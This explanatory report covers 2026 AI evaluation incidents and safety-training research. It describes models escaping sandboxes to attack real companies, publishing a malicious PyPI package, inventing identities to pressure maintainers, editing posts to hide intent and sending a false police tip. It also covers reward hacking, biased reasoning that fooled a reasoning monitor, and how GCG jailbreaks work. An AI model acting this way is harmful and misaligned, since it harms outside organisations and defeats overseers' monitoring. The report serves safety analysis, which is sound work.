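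Monitoring was less complete. An April 10 correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Training tasks that rewarded cheating

Anthropic was also repairing its training that spring. Some of its RL environments (each a task together with its computer set-up and the grader that scores it) rewarded cheating or had no honest solution. OpenAI later found the same faults in its own environments.

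In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because prompts in some other environments mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the environments. Going back three days is probably much less work than trying to train the habits out of a finished model.

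By then, staff were producing environments faster than anyone could vet them. An automatic review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that ran the environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

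During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings, and put them back only after fixing them. This is a share of environments, so it doesn't show how much of the training took place in faulty ones. The share of faulty environments may have been higher, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

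Anthropic then tested what happens without such a review by training a model of about the same class as its Opus models on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as badly.

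The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce reckless agents. It is weaker evidence about normal training, where only a minority of environments are faulty. The comparison also relied on another AI model to simulate the result of every action. Anthropic suspects that its spring review prevented worse incidents than the ones it had. That is plausible, but proving it would require training an otherwise identical production model without the review.

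### A connection that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

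All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environments. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products, as OpenAI had done in its own tests. Meta and Google reported similar events in tests with Irregular.

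In the first incident, the invented company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, so it found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 made a more elaborate attack. A document in the exercise told new employees to install a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers download code. To publish a malicious package under that name, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for one, then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package it published was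 online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them, a security company's malware scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic took some comfort from this because the model was the newest of the three. At the time, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

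### A connection left open on purpose

On July 28, two days before Anthropic published its findings, AISI discovered a different kind of failure in its own tests. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

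In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public offers of help for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. This resembles the message boards that OpenAI's agents built, although AISI ran far fewer agents.

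AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that this depended on people being careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, adds that nobody had told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so that can't be the whole explanation.

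Everyone at Irregular believed the connection was closed, so a quick check from inside the sandbox would have revealed the mistake, whereas the same check at AISI would have found the open connection its planners expected. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. A permission like this should expire whenever a stronger model arrives, so that somebody has to decide again. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except this one.

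The deliberate opening was still discovered much sooner than the accidental one. AISI ran the tests on its own systems, and its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the first unsanctioned action. A monitor of the evaluation itself might have blocked that action. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

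### The pauses and the conditions for resuming

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. It soon restarted the internal ones under new safeguards but kept outside testing of unreleased models paused for longer. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compared this with OpenAI's pauses that summer. The freeze on environments and the reassignment of engineers had come in the spring, so they weren't responses to these incidents.

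During the pause, engineers built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. If a model loses reward every time a monitor catches it, RL may teach it to avoid being caught, so Anthropic had to change the version used in training to remove that incentive.

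The company also searched recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems, but models had exploited several misconfigurations inside it. By August 31, both kinds of cyber evaluation and most RL were running again. Some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier.

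Outside organisations that test unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards must now agree to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each one. The model should first try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. The evaluator must also confirm that the task can be solved. A live monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should stop any run that crosses them.

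Under one of the new rules, a prompt should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction is clear whether or not the model has access, but if the claim is wrong, a model that reaches a real website has reason to think the website is simulated.

### The September reassessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), written after longer study of the July incidents, withdraws the claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Researchers had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

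They tested those beliefs by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the PyPI attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in about 1% of its actions. It was able to recognise them, but it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

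Next, the researchers returned the model to the moment before it committed to publishing the package and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the new evidence. It abandoned the original route completely only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Anthropic describes this willingness to risk harm for a narrow task as recklessness.

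A reminder of the permitted scope worked well for a short time. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The real run lasted about 1,880 actions, so a rule in the opening prompt would have been very far back. But these replays began when the model was already pursuing a forbidden plan, and a rule given at the start might have kept it from forming one.

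When researchers replayed the run of the research model that had stopped by itself in July, starting from various points, it usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. These models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

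Anthropic's pre-release auditing had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a cyber exercise that was impossible to solve within its limits and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. They have since added one, but Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

When Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had convincingly described its environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes, so it needs independent evidence as well, such as a log of network connections.

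The review of training found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some RL transcripts but didn't become more common during training, so the faulty environments probably don't reward it directly. More alignment training reduced it. The spring repairs may therefore have reduced recklessness more than the model's tendency to explain away evidence.

METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. Anthropic promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave its outside investigators.

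### Months between an event and its discovery

While collecting transcripts for METR's review in August, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed. One transcript, from January, revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then ran a far larger search and found no further cases as severe as these four.

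Less than three weeks after publishing that result, Anthropic discovered a different kind of mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The department still called the delay in telling the city "unacceptable".

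| Event | When it happened | When the tester found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | About seven months |
| The three incidents disclosed on July 30 | From April | July 24 | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | About three days |

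Checking a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. The six bad runs found in July were about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 5% of the transcripts, it would have had a 74% chance of missing all six. Reviewers also read transcripts only after the damage has happened.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. In another, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe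 than the earlier break-ins, and most of them were. But they involved ordinary web pages and fairly ordinary tasks, where a safeguard designed for hacking tests may not apply.

Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access from all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The company will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has abandoned some public evaluations and moved others offline. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in tests, though engineers already knew what those cases looked like. Customers' web access didn't change.

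### What building the safeguards first would have required

The most useful safeguard for the tests at Irregular would have been one of the simplest, a program inside the sandbox that tried to contact an outside address before each run and prevented the test from starting if it got an answer. Someone at Anthropic would also have needed to be responsible for the partner's settings, since each company apparently thought the arrangement was clear. Anthropic's own clusters blocked outgoing traffic after the April effort, but this did not protect a sandbox on another company's machines, and it came too late for the January incident.

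The live monitor would have taken longer to build. Anthropic had one running within six weeks of discovering the incidents, and it had been testing its models' hacking abilities since February 2025, almost a year before the first known break-in. It therefore had enough time, although a monitor built in 2025 would have had to use a weaker model to judge the activity it monitored. The company hadn't thought of a network full of invented targets as dangerous. An engineer who considers only what the sandbox contains will also miss the danger, which comes from what a capable agent can do from there.

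AISI could have copied the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand or allowed downloads only from a short list of addresses, but either would have made the test less like a real attack and might have made a model look weaker than it is. An approved download route can also become a way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's package server did. A tester who needs the open internet should therefore wait to allow the connection until a monitor that can stop the run is in place.

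A plan to build safeguards first couldn't have relied on alignment, because nobody knew that Mythos 5 would behave like this until it did. The auditors could have found out by giving it an impossible exercise in a sealed sandbox, where a failed test harms no one, but the containment would have had to work first.

Outside of evaluations, some partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing the rules for these partners.

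## When to introduce safety data within a training run

When Anthropic found bad habits in a model after three days of RL, it went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again. Pretraining is harder to repeat because it usually uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Developers still tend to leave safety until after pretraining. They train the model on web text, then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of chosen examples, some of which show how to refuse a harmful request. Since 2025, several research groups have put safety material into pretraining instead, and one has tested when in the run it should start.

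### Why safety training added last wears off

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual approach, adding safety training after pretraining, holds up under further training. They used small models with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They pretrained one on ordinary web text, fine-tuned it to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and then trained it further on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After each stage they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

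Training on mathematics nearly quadrupled the model's attack success rate, to 38.8%, which implies it was about 10% before. Nobody had tried to damage the model, and the new training data contained nothing dangerous. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records could weaken its refusals in the same way without noticing, because it would probably test only whether the model handles those records better.

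One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, a finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that Maini and colleagues cite. A model that begins with "I can't" will go on to refuse, but if something makes it begin with "Sure", it continues much as it would have before the safety training. A well-known attack called GCG exploits this by searching for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model's answer start with an agreeable word.

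*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. This would explain how training on mathematics can undo a model's refusals. Training changes a model in whatever way helps with the current examples, and mathematics problems don't reward keeping the wrapper intact. People can also remove the wrapper deliberately. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several hundred steps (small updates to the model) of extra training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing protections for models with public weights.

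### Putting safety into pretraining

Maini and colleagues wanted the model to learn about harmful material safely on first exposure. They used other models to score web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then treated each text according to its score.

The researchers rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. For example, one web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost no explanation. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. The rewritten texts came to more than 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

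Text that scored 4 or 5 was too harmful for this treatment. The researchers turned it into conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant politely refuses and explains why. They also turned those conversations into moral lessons written like educational web pages, so that the training data would present the same principles outside a chat.

They also marked harmful passages with a warning tag, a special token that never appears in safe text. They inserted the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag serves as its estimate of how harmful the text so far is.

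A method called SafeBeam uses this probability while the model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations going at once and checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each. If the tag's probabilities after four continuations are 30%, 10%, 2% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two and prefers whichever of the others the model is more likely to write. Because it always keeps half the candidates, it still produces harmful text when all of them are harmful. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove this protection by generating text without SafeBeam.

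The researchers added these measures one at a time and tested each model after the same mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

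Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The moral lessons lowered the rate by another five points, even though the model had already trained on the refusals they were based on.

When the researchers added the warning tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adding tags early, because the model with early tags had apparently also read the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons, which lower the rate to 20% without any tags. Early tags still did much better in a fairer comparison, cutting the rate by more than half, from 20% to 8.4%, while late tags cut it by a little under a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%.

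### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run

*Safety Pretraining* compared introducing safety data at the start with introducing it at the end. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested points in between. The team of five, which included four *Safety Pretraining* researchers, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, using the same rewritten texts, refusals, moral lessons and tags. Each run took six to seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

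One run included the safety data from the beginning, another added it after 20% of training (120 billion tokens), and a third added it after 60% (360 billion tokens). The second and third runs used only safe text until then, and a fourth used only safe text throughout. All four models then received the same fine-tuning for instructions and safety, followed by the same training on mathematics.

The researchers tested every model with ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten likeliest, and with SafeBeam. The best starting point depended on which of the two they used:

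| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning for instructions and safety | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After the mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, which fits the earlier result of 43.8%. The timing of safety data mattered most after the mathematics training, so it affects how long safety lasts more than how safe the model looks initially. The paper charts the attack success rates without printing the values, so their order is more reliable than the gaps between them.

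SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it depends on the model predicting where a warning tag belongs, and starting early gives the model more training on tags. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lasts longer if a model first trains on a broad range of safe text, but this is a guess they didn't test separately. A later start also leaves less of the run for safety data. The model that started at 20% trained for 480 billion tokens on the mix that included it, compared with 240 billion for the model that started at 60%. This makes the effects of timing and quantity hard to separate, although the model that started at 20% beat the one that started at 0% in some tests despite having less safety data.

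The GCG result doesn't fit this explanation of SafeBeam. If practice with the tags were all that mattered, the model that started at 0% should also have resisted these attacks best. The researchers called the result surprising, and it is a good reason not to assume that everyone who uses tags should start at 0%.

Introducing safety data early did not visibly reduce capability. The models' average scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning were 37.2% when safety data was introduced at the start of training, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Differences this small could easily be chance, so they don't prove that early safety data makes a model more capable, but they also don't support the expectation that safety data makes a model noticeably worse.

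The researchers also checked whether the models refused harmless requests. With ordinary decoding, introducing safety data early made the models slightly more helpful. With SafeBeam, it made them refuse harmless requests slightly more often, but the answers they did give were more useful.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using only a model's internal activity. It worked best on models that had seen tagged text from the start. This could help developers who build monitors from such classifiers, as OpenAI has done, but the difference was small. In the models' last layer, all the scores were between about 0.78 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

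### What the delay consisted of

The finding that a start at 20% of the training run was often best does not support postponing safety work. Harmful text had already been filtered out, so the model that started at 20% was protected from its first token. In the runs with warning tags, the tags were attached to harmful passages, so starting the safety data also introduced harmful text, and a later start kept the model away from it for longer.

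None of the four models was trained on unfiltered web text first and safety data afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether that order would work. The closest evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining*, where a model trained on ordinary web text and given safety training at the end lost much of its safety after further training on mathematics.

Introducing safety data 20% of the way through a run also gives a developer very little extra time to prepare. In these runs, 20% was about 31 hours. Even in a 90-day pretraining run it would be 18 days, which is probably too short to build a classifier, score the data and rewrite 100 billion tokens. The developer has to do nearly all of this before the run begins, whichever starting point is best.

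The models were also tiny by 2026 standards and had no tools. Sam and colleagues tested whether a model would write something harmful in up to 256 tokens. An agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face does damage through hundreds of actions, most of which look harmless on their own. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed on agents' reliability and on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The best percentage could be quite different for a frontier model.

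*Beyond Safe Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses part of this problem. It argues that cleaning each text separately isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour. It proposes inserting short safety assessments of the passage so far at regular intervals in the pretraining text, so that the model learns to write them itself. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including fine-tuning. These models were as small as those in the timing experiment, but repeatedly checking everything so far might suit an agent better than refusing at the start of an answer.

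### Knowledge the model never gets

O'Brien and colleagues used filtering for a different purpose, to build a model that could not help with biological weapons because it had never learned the relevant biology. They couldn't responsibly test for real weapons knowledge, so they used a public set of questions on related but harmless topics.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed immediately. In the two-stage version, a small classifier decided which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so it is one of the least computationally demanding safeguards a developer can add. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered text did poorly on the biology questions but about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text.

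The filtered models also substantially resisted attacks that fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing biology, in 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as much training as the best protections added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning can quickly restore an ability that has only been suppressed, but the filtered models had to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

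This seems to contradict the finding that training a model only on safe text makes it less safe, probably because the two experiments measured different things. A model needs specialised knowledge to help someone misuse a virus but very little to write an insult or a threatening letter. Filtering can remove the specialised knowledge, but a model needs examples to learn to refuse. Developers can remove a narrow body of dangerous knowledge and also add examples of how to handle everything else.

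O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous knowledge if it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it. Disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with outside documents. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard for an agent that can look up the missing information on the web.

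Developers have to choose what to filter from the pretraining data before they know how capable the model will be. Once a model has trained on a text, reliably removing what it learned may require pretraining it again.

### Alignment data just before and during RL

The safety data discussed so far mostly taught models to handle harmful requests. Laboratories also worry about models that act badly without being asked, and safety data added late in training has worked surprisingly well against this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested their suspicion that models learn to misbehave partly from the many stories and articles in which AI systems do so. They added documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and does the right thing, making up about 1% of the training text. In test scenarios with two possible actions, the model's share of bad choices fell from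 45% to 9%. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the original model had hardly any preference, while the new one strongly preferred the good action.

They also varied when the model saw the documents. When they spread the documents through the whole run, the model chose badly in 13.2% of cases after the usual fine-tuning. When they added the documents only in the last 1% of the run, it did so in 15.2%. The late version used one eleventh as many of these documents and lost less capability, averaging 47% on ordinary tests, compared with 45% for the version with documents throughout and 49% for a model without them.

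Unlike the models in the timing experiment, these models trained on unfiltered web text before the late documents, so the result is evidence that a developer can repair some attitudes near the end of pretraining. The evidence covers only choices between two written options, made by models too weak to act as agents, and Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives RL. They found that the documents didn't help prevent the general bad behavior that can result from later training on a narrow set of bad examples.

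Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, and got much less encouraging results. In their invented task, the model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, one model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

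The researchers then repeated the practice with 164 of the examples changed so that the correct answer was the profitable ship, in violation of the charter. The changed examples made up 2% of the practice data, but the model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interviewer would not have noticed the change.

Laboratories should take this seriously because their own training can contain conflicting examples, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its RL environments in the spring. Choosing ships is much simpler than programming, so the 2% figure may not carry over. But if anything similar happens in frontier models, good documents early in training won't make up for carelessly designed RL tasks later.

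RL weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after RL in which the model answered without reasoning first. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship. Baines and colleagues point out that frontier companies may use different methods from theirs.

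Early data alone also did not make the model follow a rule reliably. The researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples, though the model had already read descriptions and demonstrations of both. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Both models followed the five practised rules almost perfectly. The benefit for the two unpractised rules shrank when the researchers replaced the demonstrations with the same amount of general description. Even with demonstrations in the early data, a developer who needs a rule followed every time therefore also has to include it in the practice examples.

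A developer can also put alignment data into RL itself. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 5% of the RL data rewarded beneficial traits and the other 95% was the usual mix. A comparison model was trained on only the usual mix, with the same amount of computing power. The score for beneficial traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and the model also did better on separate alignment tests, including one for deceptive tool use, which the added data didn't cover. The experiment shows that a developer can train for alignment while the model is still gaining capability. It doesn't show that this works better than adding alignment last, because no model received the same data after RL.

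## How hobby, commercial and frontier projects differ

In most of the cases so far, a project gave an agent new access or abilities before it had a working safeguard for them. The projects differed in what was missing, who noticed and how long it took them to notice.

| Case | When the access or capability appeared | Did a safeguard exist? | Did it cover the run? | Who or what noticed | Time to notice | Added later |
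|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's open control pages | December 2025 | Login, as an option | Only if the owner set it up | An outside security tester | Up to seven weeks | Compulsory login |
| Replit's deleted database | By July 2025 | Rollback, but no separate test database | Rollback did | The customer | When he next looked | Separate databases, planning-only mode |
| MCP servers without access rules | November 2024 | No shared standard | No | The maintainers | Known at release | Optional authorization rules, after about four months |
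| OpenAI's long-running model | By about May 2026 | Sandbox and monitoring | Yes | OpenAI staff | Quickly, for the stray public post | Monitor that reads whole sessions |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Internet access by late May 2026 | Monitoring | No | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two days, then nine days | Monitoring of all frontier RL runs and tests |
| OpenAI's September escape | September 2026 | Network filter and monitor | Yes | The monitor | 15 minutes | Training without live internet |
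| Anthropic's cyber tests | January 2026 | Classifiers and monitoring on products | No | Staff searching old records | Up to about seven months | Live blocking monitor |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | Network controls in other tests | No | General security monitoring | Three days | No open internet as standard |

Small projects tend to lack safeguards, while large ones tend to have them but not apply them everywhere. OpenClaw left its users to set up the login, and MCP had no shared access rules. The laboratories usually had the safeguard already, but had switched it off or never extended it to the run in question.

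How quickly a project notices an incident has little to do with its size or budget. OpenAI's monitor detected the September incident in 15 minutes because it was connected to the run. Replit's customer found his database empty when he came back to his app. Anthropic has far more money and staff than Replit, but it took about seven months to find the January break-in because it had no live monitor on those tests.

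This comparison is rough, since the table includes only failures that became public. Anthropic found the January break-in by searching records that a hobbyist probably wouldn't have kept, so hobby projects may have had many failures that nobody will discover.

### Causes of the differences

Frontier developers usually have weeks or months between a model's first run and its public release, whereas Steinberger published his tool in the month he started it. The extra time is probably the frontier developers' greatest advantage, because they can find a failure before any customer depends on the system. But they also give models the most access and remove the most protections during this period, so the extra time helps only if somebody is watching what the models do.

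Replit had no separate database for testing its agent, and OpenClaw's users tried their agents on their everyday computers. The laboratories had sandboxes, but engineers who trust a sandbox feel free to switch off the classifiers and monitors inside it, which leaves no other safeguard if the sandbox has a flaw. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that the boundary has to include every system that receives an agent's output or acts on it. His researchers presented seven cases in which restricted coding tools got past their limits through trusted software outside the sandbox. Karliner's company sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but OpenAI's package server failed in the same way.

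Somebody also has to be able to stop the work. Steinberger couldn't stop other people's copies of OpenClaw, while AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had people on call in June, but they advised that the run could continue. The New York Times' account of the two employees who warned executives suggests one reason is that stopping a test can delay a release. A hobbyist has no release date to meet, but also has nobody on call to stop a run overnight.

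Karliner recommends making a named person responsible for alerts and giving an agent more autonomy only after a test shows that shutdown works. OpenAI's automatic stop would have failed that test in September.

Mostly the largest companies write down thresholds, and these have some effect. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a capability that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company, and no hobby or commercial project in the table did anything similar. But most thresholds call for safeguards at deployment. OpenAI never meant to deploy the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a deployment rule would not have required anyone to monitor it.

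The last cause is who suffers when something goes wrong. Replit's customer lost his own data, could see it at once and complained in public, and the chief executive replied two days later. The strangers who installed a malicious package from Anthropic's test had no reason to suspect an AI company, so they couldn't complain to Anthropic, and only the people who ran the test were likely to connect it with the damage. OpenClaw's users are in between, since an agent's owner usually notices a deleted inbox but may never hear about the person his agent pushed off a waiting list.

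### Are professionals more careful?

Frontier laboratories have more safeguards, written rules and staff assigned to find problems than hobby projects do. They also run stronger models than anyone else, in larger numbers, and sometimes with the protections removed.

A hobbyist usually uses a model that a laboratory has already trained for safety. For a few days in July 2026, someone who rented GPT-5.6 Sol had a safer version than the one OpenAI was testing, because the rented version included OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI had a good reason to remove them for the test, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the version without them.

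The training a hobbyist's model comes with doesn't limit its access, which the hobbyist chooses. A well-behaved model can still delete an inbox if it forgets an instruction and has permission to delete. A hobby project is therefore most likely to fail at containment. When it does, the owner typically loses messages or passwords, while a laboratory's agents can get into another company's production servers. The harm from hobby projects can still add up, because hundreds of mistakes on separate computers attract less attention than one large break-in.

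Companies that sell agents often leave part of the safety work to their customers. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets customers build agents that act when a record changes. By default, someone must approve an action, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use and customers can't inspect the underlying model, so each could reasonably think the other has checked the result.

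### What agent developers publish

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about the safety of 30 widely used agents, as of December 31, 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct them. The developers of only four agents replied with substantive comments.

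Only four of the 30 agents had a documented safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only three agents had outside testing on record. Nine had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. The developers of 15 agents referred to a general safety framework, so publishing principles was much more common than publishing results.

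All four of those evaluations come from companies that also build frontier models, which supports the usual view of professionals, at least for the largest companies. But most of the other 26 agents also come from professional companies. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and nine of those 13 had no published safety evaluation of the agent.

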